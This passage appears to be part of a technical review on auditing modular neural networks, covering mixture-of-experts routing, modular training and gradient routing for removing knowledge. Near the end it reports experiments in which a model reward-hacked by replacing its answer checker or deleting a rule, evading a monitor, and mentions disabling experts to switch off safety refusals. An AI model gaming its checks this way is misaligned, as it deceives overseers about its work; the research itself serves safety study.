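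$$s = W_r\,x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $W_r$ holds the router's weights, $s_i$ is the score of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its share. $T$ is the set of selected experts, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Some models rescale the selected shares so that they add up to 1 again.

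Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two, and the token is the list (1, 2, 5). The router multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results:

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 2, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | 1, −1, 0 | −1 | 0.03 |

The router selects A and B. If A outputs 5 and B outputs −2, the layer's output is 0.64 × 5 + 0.24 × (−2), or about 2.7. C and D do not run, which halves the computation.

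A small change in the token can change which experts the router chooses. At (1.9, 2, 5) it still chooses A and B, but at (2.1, 2, 5) it chooses B and C. The third number doesn't affect the choice because all its router weights are zero, but the selected experts can still use it.

Real models have many more experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, has 16 layers, each with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, and its router selects eight experts per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and also uses eight per layer. Without a correction during training, the router tends to use a few experts and rarely select the rest, so developers usually add a load-balancing penalty that pushes it to use all the experts about equally.

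### Fewer concepts per dimension in toy models

A router could send concepts to different experts, which share no neurons, and so reduce the interference that superposition causes. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea on tiny networks that had to compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it.

In the main comparison, each network had 20 internal dimensions to represent 100 features. The dense network kept all 20 together, and the others divided them into four experts of five dimensions, ten of two or twenty of one. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and networks with more experts packed in fewer.

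The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately at every setting, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Many experts had no clear speciality. Among 1,000 experts from networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 did not represent a single feature cleanly.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean low superposition, which doesn't guarantee readable neurons, because concepts can share neurons without interfering. They also warn that their results may not carry over to large transformers, where nobody knows the true features.

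### Probes limited to a few neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real language models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a concept is present. If a probe succeeds using one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept, but if it needs 64, the model has probably spread the concept across them.

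To choose the neurons, the researchers calculated

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|,$$

the difference between neuron $j$'s average activation $h_j$ with and without the concept. They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trained the probe on those alone. A neuron that averages 3.0 inside superscripts and 0.2 elsewhere has a difference of 2.8, so it would come before one that averages 1.5 and 1.0.

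They compared six dense models with six mixture-of-experts models on 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. The limit $k$ ranged from 1 to 64. For each concept, they tried every layer, and every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and combines the share of flagged tokens that have the concept with the share of the concept's tokens that the probe flags.

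Probes that used a single neuron often scored close to perfect on experts but much worse on dense models. The gap shrank as the number of neurons, $k$, grew. Models that run a smaller share of their experts did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, beat Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8. Mixtral still beat the dense models matched with it.

OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, each have about seven billion parameters. OLMoE uses about one billion of them per token, while OLMo uses them all. One-neuron probes scored clearly lower on OLMo, so having more parameters can't explain OLMoE's advantage.

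### Filtered tokens and the best of many experts

Two features of the design could favour the modular models. First, Herbst and colleagues tested an expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 superscripts in scientific papers and 100 footnote marks in news reports. In a dense model, a probe for superscripts that uses this neuron would be correct for half of the tokens it flags, giving an F1 of 0.67. If the same neuron were in an expert that receives only scientific papers, its F1 would rise to 1 because the router had already filtered out the footnote marks, even though the neuron itself had not changed.

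The researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. It filters tokens whenever the model runs, so the neuron is cleaner in use, but a full explanation of the neuron would have to include the router's rule for selecting the expert. Scoring the neuron only on tokens the expert receives also hides misses. If the router sends only 20 of the 100 superscripts to this expert, the neuron still scores 1 on the tokens it receives, but an auditor who watched it for superscripts would miss the other 80. Scoring each probe on all tokens, and counting an expert as silent when the router doesn't select it, would measure both effects.

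The other problem is that the best of many scores can be high partly by luck, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. Luck also affects each expert's score more because experts are tested on fewer tokens. With 5,000 tokens per concept and a quarter held back for testing, a dense layer gets 1,250 test tokens, while an expert that receives an eighth of the tokens gets about 156.

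Suppose every layer and every expert would classify 80% of tokens correctly in the long run. By chance, the best of the 32 layers would then score about 82% and the best of the 1,024 experts about 90%, even though all are equally accurate. The same bias could contribute to the trend with sparser routing, because Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, each of which receives a smaller share of the tokens.

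Real experts do differ, and if one specialises in superscripts, picking the one that scores best is the right way to find it. But the size of its advantage remains uncertain. The researchers could check it by choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another.

Other comparisons of the two architectures show a less clear advantage. Cammarata's preliminary audits of individual neurons found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once and separates the features they share from those specific to one. This autoencoder captured about 87% of the variation in the models' activations and found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one. The features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were also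 active more often, though one would expect narrow specialists to be active less often. Nobody has yet checked what these features mean.

### One-sentence labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, a person might be able to describe the whole expert in one sentence. This would make an audit much shorter, since OLMoE has about a million expert neurons but only 1,024 experts.

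Herbst and colleagues had a language model label every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the passages where it changed the residual stream most, measured by the size of its output multiplied by the weight the router gave it. The labelling model was given 20 of these passages and the words the expert made more likely. A second model then used the label to try to separate ten more of the expert's strongest passages from ten that belonged to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 on this test.

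The labels describe narrow tasks more often than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX formatting commands, and another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

The researchers also tested whether labels predict an expert's influence on new text. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences in which the expert should act on one word and promote another. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, it should act on "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the word it should promote. This result is weaker than it seems, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any selected expert that promotes the word will be in the top eight.

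The result for the control sentences, which were written for other experts, also needs careful interpretation, because the router didn't select the labelled expert for 80% of them but wouldn't select an average expert 87.5% of the time. More usefully, the router consistently selected the expert for sentences written to match its label. The test added up each expert's contribution without switching any expert off, so it doesn't show what the model would do without a given expert.

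The labelling model gave one expert the label of predicting the second half of abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The label failed because the same expert also continued "An" as "Answers", "j" as "jungle" and "N" as "Nissen". Labels that cover only the most common case are likely because the method examines only an expert's 40 strongest passages, while an average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens in the search.

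### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the router gives a large share of the weight to the same few experts whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. In three models, they recorded the share the router gave each expert at the last token of each question. They defined a "standing committee" as the group of experts that were among the top choices in more than 80% of domains and kept a high, steady rank.

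The committees had between one and five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, compared with 6.25% under equal weighting. For each pair of domains, the researchers also divided the number of top experts on both domains' lists by the number on either list. The average was about 0.87. Two lists of eight experts that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78, so the lists for different domains were usually almost identical.

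DeepSeek-V2-Lite normally answered 39% of questions correctly. It answered 12% correctly with the committee in one early layer switched off, and 3% with the one in the last layer switched off, mostly because it stopped giving an answer at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not switch off random or equally heavily used experts for comparison, so the drop may show only that a model performs worse when it loses the experts that carry most of a layer's routing weight.

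The choice of the last token may also exaggerate how general these experts are. An exam question may end with a question mark or a standard instruction whether it concerns algebra or law, and the same experts could handle that ending each time. The researchers repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but most of the members were different. Across the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the web committees have 28 members, and only eight are also in the exam committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one, so a few experts may be true generalists, but the other 20 members depended on the kind of text.

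*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that models used nearly the same experts to read prompts with quite different meanings. The experts differed between prompts once the models began to write, so an auditor who recorded only the reading stage would miss the difference.

### Unrelated features behind one routing choice

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied why the router selects an expert. They applied sparse autoencoders to the activations before the router and found the 20 features that best predicted each expert's use. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

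The researchers reasoned that if each expert covered one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random selection but still cover many different things. Requiring a single cluster is a strict standard, because with 50 clusters a subject such as medicine might occupy several, for anatomy, diseases and procedures. But some of the experts' descriptions are hard to explain that way. One expert served both C and C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another served medical conditions and electronic components.

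The router also responds to many features at once. Lasy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict routing from a limited number of each token's active features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.28 with one feature and 0.79 with 128. In layer 16, it rose from 0.09 to 0.44 over the same range. An auditor looking only at the strongest feature would usually fail to predict which experts the router selects.

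They suggest two reasons why a single expert handles unrelated material. An expert can handle both preprocessor directives and herbs with little interference because the two rarely appear together. Load balancing may add to the mixing when developers apply it to small batches of text. If a batch is mostly about medicine and the load-balancing penalty still requires equal use of all experts, the router has to spread the medical tokens across them.

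This also answers an apparent objection from the toy models. A router that separates concepts likely to interfere with each other will group unrelated concepts in the same expert. Each neuron in that expert can then represent a single concept because the expert as a whole handles a mixture of unrelated ones.

### Three measurements of the same expert

Most of these findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. An expert could have one neuron for preprocessor directives and another for herbs, and each would pass a one-neuron probe. If the expert had its largest effects on code, a label based on the passages where those effects were strongest would mention only preprocessor directives, and would score well on other such passages. An account of when the router selects the expert would have to include both directives and herbs. The expert could also belong to a standing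 committee on one set of programming questions and rarely be selected for a different set.

The findings conflict on whether one sentence can describe a whole expert. Lasy and colleagues reran the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues with a stricter test. They used 15 passages where the router had selected the expert and 85 where it had not. They drew the 15 from all the expert's uses, not only the strongest, and required a clear match with the label. The scores fell from above 0.8 for most experts to an average of 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

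Part of the fall comes from the mix of passages. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the original test but 0.26 on the stricter one. Even so, the average of 0.31 on the stricter test is only slightly better than that baseline. The stricter test is more relevant to an audit, because the auditor needs to know everything an expert does, not just where it has its largest effects.

RouterInterp, the paper's own method, produces a longer description of each expert from 45 features and scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. These scores are a real improvement, but on gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages that matched a description had used the expert. Adding features also makes the descriptions longer, and the last 20 features raised the score by only about 0.03.

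Expert boundaries can help an auditor even if an expert has several jobs. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of features. Together, these dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs. Dictionaries of the same total size that ignored which expert had run explained 48.1%. When the researchers randomly reassigned experts to dictionaries for every passage, the figure fell to 38.7%.

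This experiment is better evidence than Luthra's that dividing the reading tool helps, because it had controls of equal size. Some of the gain may come from geometry, since each expert can write to at most a quarter of the layer's dimensions, and knowing which expert is active reveals which ones. Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether people can understand the resulting features or whether the model depends on them.

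### Opacity at the router

Each of the router's scores is a weighted sum, so an auditor with the weights can recompute every choice exactly. In the example with four experts, the router chose A and B because the token's first two numbers were 1 and 2. To explain the choice in words, the auditor would have to know what those two numbers represent. They come from the residual stream, which is as hard to interpret in mixture-of-experts models as in dense ones.

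Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick base this conclusion on a mathematical result that they checked on five models. Tokens with similar internal states must receive similar scores, so experts specialise only to the extent that the model has already arranged its internal states by topic or function. Understanding the specialisation is therefore at least as hard as understanding those states. It may be harder, because the router can send different states to the same experts. In the example, (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −40) produce identical scores.

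Ye and colleagues split each token's internal state into a visible part, which affects the router's scores, and a hidden part, which cannot, like the third number in the example. The visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but predicted the next layer's choice only about 35% of the time. The hidden part predicted the next layer's choice 65–75% of the time. The part hidden from one router therefore helps determine the next router's choice, so an auditor can't examine only the visible part.

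One proposal is to read the sequence of experts a token visits instead of examining single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. In gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning followed the same path through nine layers.

To test whether the visible part produces this grouping, the researchers sorted tokens separately by each part of their internal state. An automated judge rated almost all the groups as coherent. But ten tokens from a group based on the hidden part included only 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the visible part, so the hidden-part groups were mostly repetitions of one token. The paths do seem to reflect a token's function in its context, but there are too many for an auditor to read them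 all. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, even if the auditor follows only the top expert in each layer. Sampling paths may still reveal common functions.

Routing records help auditors locate where a behaviour might arise. For each token, an auditor can list exactly which experts ran at each layer, and the others had no effect there. Lasy and colleagues cite experiments in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. They add that such a result shows that an expert takes part in a behaviour but does not rule out other roles. An auditor who recommended removing those experts would therefore need to test the model's other abilities. Routing records also need protection, because which experts run can reveal what a user asked.

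A check of one expert is less reliable after the parts are combined. An OLMoE layer can select its eight experts in about 4.4 billion ways, and the next layer receives only the sum of their outputs. An expert tested on its usual tokens may also receive unfamiliar ones if the text changes. The router may give some warning of this. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the words in a passage, the largest share the router gave any expert fell. An auditor could use low shares to find inputs that earlier tests of the experts did not cover, though scrambled text is much easier to recognise than a plausible but unusual request.

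Developers could also change how work is divided among the experts. Lasy and colleagues point to models with far more experts than usual, whose routing is easier to interpret, but one such design needs so many experts that it loses some of the efficiency that made the architecture popular. Alternatively, developers could use labels during training to assign each module its job, instead of leaving the router to learn the division.

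## Networks trained to form separate modules

Developers who want a cleaner division than a learned router provides can penalize connections during training and see which groups form. An auditor then still has to find out what each module does. Developers can also choose some weights in advance and let only those weights learn a particular kind of material. This produces a labelled module, but an auditor has to check how much of the labelled ability it contains.

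### Charging for long connections

An ordinary network has no geometry. If two neurons in the same layer trade places and keep their connections, the output stays the same and so do the usual penalties on weights. Nothing in training therefore encourages neurons that work together to sit together. In a brain, by contrast, long connections are costly. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imposed a similar cost on artificial networks and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position and trained the network to minimise

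$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and $\lambda$ sets how much wiring costs. The full version also charges for each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input.

Suppose a neuron has one connection of length 1 and weight 0.2, and another of length 3 and weight 0.9. The wiring cost is 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, reducing the long connection's weight by 0.1 lowers the wiring term in the loss by 0.003, so training will make that change unless it raises the prediction error by more than 0.003. The same reduction in the short connection's weight lowers the wiring term by only 0.001.

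Sometimes the network needs the long connection, so about every 200 steps the program tries swapping the positions of neurons within a layer. If the two receiving neurons in the example trade places, the network still computes the same thing, but the heavy connection becomes the short one and the penalty falls to 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5.

On small problems, the resulting structure was easy to see. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas that used different inputs, it split into two parallel parts with no visible connections between them. Another network, which learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, kept only six useful hidden neurons, and the researchers could write it out as a single formula. The loss in performance was usually modest. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and errors on three formula tasks grew by factors of 1.3 to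 11 but stayed small.

Visible modules can still be hard to interpret. One network learned to add numbers modulo 59, which is like telling the time on a clock with 59 hours. It formed three modules and answered every question correctly, but removing any one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%. It seems likely that each module only narrows down the answer and that the network needs all three to settle on it. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if each of three voters were reliable, the remaining two would still agree after one left. An auditor who studied the modules one at a time would miss how the network combines their evidence.

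The layout also depends on the random starting weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to these weights changed the wiring near the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. Different random starts produced more varied layouts. An auditor's map of one network may therefore be wrong for a second network trained on the same data.

### Finding and testing modules in small agents

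*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied a wiring cost to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents moved through tiny grids. In one task, they had to reach the correct one of two keys. In the other, which had two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions, they had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. Each agent's decision network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

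The researchers wanted a program to find the modules, because judging by eye is subjective and impractical for large networks. They started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that looks for the grouping with the highest Newman modularity. It tends to cut up modules in layered networks, where neurons connect only to the layers directly before and after their own. Soligo and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring groups for as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One was isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it:

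$$I = \frac{W_{\text{inside}}}{W_{\text{inside}} + W_{\text{crossing}}}.$$

A module with a total weight of 18 inside it and 2 crossing its boundary has an isolation of 0.9. The second score measured how well the groups found in the wiring matched groups of neurons whose activity rose and fell together. Unlike Newman's measure, this score takes into account what the neurons do.

The modules handled movement along different axes. The researchers tested this by setting all of a module's weights to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one network this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it reduced up and down moves by 95%. The division was less clear in a network trained with a weaker wiring cost, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

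The researchers also reversed the sign of every weight in a module. In the network with the 95% reduction, up and down moves originally succeeded 37 times for every failure. Disabling the module lowered this to nine, and reversing its weights produced 103 failures for every success. These tests are good evidence that the modules control movement along particular axes, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then caused it.

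By the time the wiring cost was high enough for modules to appear, the agents' average success had fallen by about 12% on the obstacle tasks and 0.8% on the key task. As Soligo and colleagues raised the cost further, the obstacle networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles, until some used only the goal's position. Such a network is easier to read partly because it has stopped using information it needs to avoid collisions. A developer who chose the network that was easiest to read would therefore have chosen a worse agent, although an auditor could see which connections were missing.

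The method did help expose a flaw in an agent that played Pong. The agent's sparse wiring showed that it depended strongly on the position of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. An opponent that moved differently could therefore have confused the agent. Other researchers had already found this problem by another method. Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without that input, and its performance dropped only slightly.

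### Charging for connections between clusters

A training penalty can also discourage connections between groups directly, without assigning positions to neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that training small networks to divide more cleanly into clusters reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the clusters in existing trained models were highly entangled, and added a term to the training loss that discourages interaction between clusters. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 weights. If it divides into four equal clusters that do not interact, at most 1,024 of those weights (4 × 16 × 16) can be nonzero.

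For each class of image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the researchers measured the size of the circuit, the part of the network involved in recognising that class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. For handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8% to 68%. In another test, about 30% of examples needed all four clusters of an ordinary network, compared with about 1% in a clustered network.

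Smaller circuits would give an auditor less to examine, but the clusters may not specialise in different tasks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) notes that Golechha and colleagues obtained smaller circuits without making the clusters more specialised by task. This is possible because a network can divide its work in ways that do not match the tasks people care about. For example, one cluster might process the left half of every image and another the right half. They would need to exchange little information, yet both would help recognise every class.

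Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the link between structure and function in simple artificial networks that they could control precisely. Dividing a network into modules did not generally guarantee that the modules would specialise, except when the division was extreme. The clear results for the grid agents are consistent with this, because the wiring penalty removed about 90% or more of their parameters and the tasks divided naturally into directions of movement.

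### Choosing which weights learn

Developers can avoid searching for a module's job by assigning one during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient for every weight, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example:

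$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(z) \odot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z).$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell(z)$ is the error on example $z$, and $m(z)$ usually contains a 1 for each weight that may learn from the example and a 0 for every other weight. The original method can also apply masks at intermediate points in the network, but the formula shows the simplest case.

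Suppose a model has one general weight, currently 0.50, and one weight reserved for biology, currently 0.20. A biology text gives them gradients of 0.3 and −0.4, and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights to 0.47 and 0.24. With the mask, the general weight stays at 0.50 and only the biology weight changes, to 0.24. After many such steps, most of what the model learned from labelled biology texts should be in the reserved weights, and developers can remove it by setting those weights to zero.

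Researchers hope this works even when some biology texts have no label. Once the reserved weights are good at biology, training on an unlabelled biology text may also change mostly those weights, because they already respond to it. Researchers call this effect absorption, and it matters because nobody can correctly label all the text used to train a large model.

### Measuring what leaks out of the module

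*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant called selective gradient masking. Labelled examples of the material to be removed update only the reserved weights. For some of the text known to be harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that it learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model.

Their first model had 64 million parameters and was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to be able to remove its Spanish, so they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for that language. They then left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured leakage, meaning how much the rest of the model learned from that text. They measured it by training ordinary models on English plus known amounts of Spanish and finding which amount gave the same loss on Spanish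 as their model had after removal.

In one run, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 0.965 / 144, or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering out the labelled text and training on the rest has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these are all very small models.

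In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. At the same level of general knowledge, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5–6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

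To check whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, the researchers retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The comparison included RMU, a method intended to remove knowledge from a model after training.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
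| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Recovering the lost ability thus took about two-thirds as much biology text as the full model had originally seen, which is strong evidence that little of the knowledge remained elsewhere. The model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse in general, since a filtered model with the same general performance relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

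### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules beside the main MLP in every layer. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off. The formula resembles that of a mixture-of-experts layer, but labels on the training data determine which modules are on, and no learned router takes part. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

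The separation is deliberately incomplete. Text about virology always updates the virology module, but in this experiment it also updated the shared weights half the time. A higher rate improves the model's knowledge of virology, but more of that knowledge remains after the module is removed. An auditor should therefore ask for the rate, which a user can't infer from the finished model's answers.

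The researchers measured removal by how far through its training an ordinary model had reached the same loss. A score of 0.6 means that the model with a module removed predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Removal can work well and still leave a score this high, because a model learns general English from other text. In an experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM scored 0.61 after removal. On the stories meant for every user, GRAM scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

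With complete labels, GRAM roughly matched filtering at every size, and the gap between removed and retained subjects was wider in larger models. The two largest sizes were each trained only once. GRAM's advantage over filtering was greater with incomplete labels. When half the training data for the 800-million-parameter model was unlabeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85.

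The researchers also tried to restore each removed subject by retraining on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a method meant to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect. The attack was mild, since it used only a little over 1% as much text on each subject as the original training. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

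### Removing a habit of cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradient routing against reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend. The researchers froze an existing model and added two sets of new neurons, one of them reserved for unwanted behaviour. When a monitor caught the model cheating, only the reserved set learned from that attempt. Both sets learned from everything else, and the researchers removed the reserved set after training.

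In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed or by deleting the rule against reusing numbers. The monitor could detect only the replaced checks. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, and an auditor relying on that monitor would have missed this cheating.

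With gradient routing, the complete model cheated by replacing the check in up to 38% of attempts, but removing one set of neurons eliminated almost all cheating. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model with that set removed solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the model had before training. A control model with the same two sets of neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one set was removed, so the difference was due to the routing.

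This experiment does not show that the module absorbed cheating the monitor had missed. The model rarely tried the undetected methods during training, probably because the detectable one already earned full reward. Some of the six toy tasks given to a much smaller model provide better evidence. In those tasks, undetected cheating continued throughout training but became much rarer after the module was removed.

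Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and one trained with all the cheating sessions removed both cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating and the benefit was unclear. They ran each training method only once.

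The result concerns what the model tends to do, not what it can do. Because the original weights were frozen, anyone who had them could remove all the added neurons and recover a model that cheats when asked. For biology, by contrast, Shilov and colleagues trained the whole model from the start, and the knowledge was mostly absent from the remaining weights.

### Missing labels and rebuilt skills

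All these methods rely on labelled examples resembling the unlabelled ones. They did in the Spanish experiment, because labels were missing at random, so Spanish stories without labels looked just like those with them. But a monitor's mistakes usually follow a pattern. If a monitor misses a type of cheating that has little in common with the types it catches, the reserved weights may not respond to that type, and the remaining weights can learn it. Ward and colleagues list this as a way their method can fail. Useful skills may also develop in the reserved weights and be lost when those weights are removed.

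The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each text would change each group of weights and found that Spanish text mainly affected the weights reserved for Spanish. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in exploratory experiments on their toy tasks. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains why their method worked well when labels were missing, but they have not tested this directly.

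Even perfect labels would not help if an ability has no distinct body of training text. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a desired one. Deception, for example, requires a model to keep track of what someone else believes, tell a consistent story and write persuasively, all of which it can learn from novels. If developers routed only labelled lies to a module, removing the module would leave these skills in the rest of the model, which could still combine them to deceive.

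The knowledge experiments would not detect this kind of recovery, because they measured how well models predict text, not whether they can complete a long task with their remaining skills. A user can also supply missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as data filtering does, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

### Auditing a model with removable modules

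A removable module largely allows an auditor to locate the parts responsible for a labelled ability, because the auditor can switch it off and measure what is lost. In GRAM, the auditor can also turn a module up gradually from zero to full strength, which restored performance on its subject to the usual level and left general performance unchanged. But the label identifies only what the module is for. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, and explaining how they work is as difficult as explaining any other dense network. The method also doesn't help locate an ability that nobody labelled.

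Auditors can predict behaviour on new inputs only to a limited extent. They can expect a model without its virology module to do badly on virology, but they can't tell from this how it will handle an unusual request on another subject. The tiny networks trained with a wiring cost are easier to predict, because when a whole network can be written as one formula, an auditor can calculate its answer for any input.

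Results from testing modules separately mostly still held when Roland and colleagues combined the modules. GRAM predicted virology text equally well with only the virology module on and with all four on, even though it had never trained with all four on. By contrast, Dragon Hatchling's joined translators mixed their languages. One likely reason for the difference is that GRAM sometimes switched on a random module while training on general text, so the shared weights adapted to having it on. Four modules still allow 16 combinations, and an auditor should test the ones that users will receive. The tests should also come after all other training, because Roland and colleagues do not know whether teaching the model to follow instructions would weaken the separation.

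The auditor can reproduce the examined state with just the fixed weights and a record of which modules were on. A company could use one set of weights and turn the virology module on for a hospital and off for the public. A certificate for the public version would not cover a request that the company's server mistakenly sent to the hospital version.

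## Teams of AI agents: modules that exchange messages

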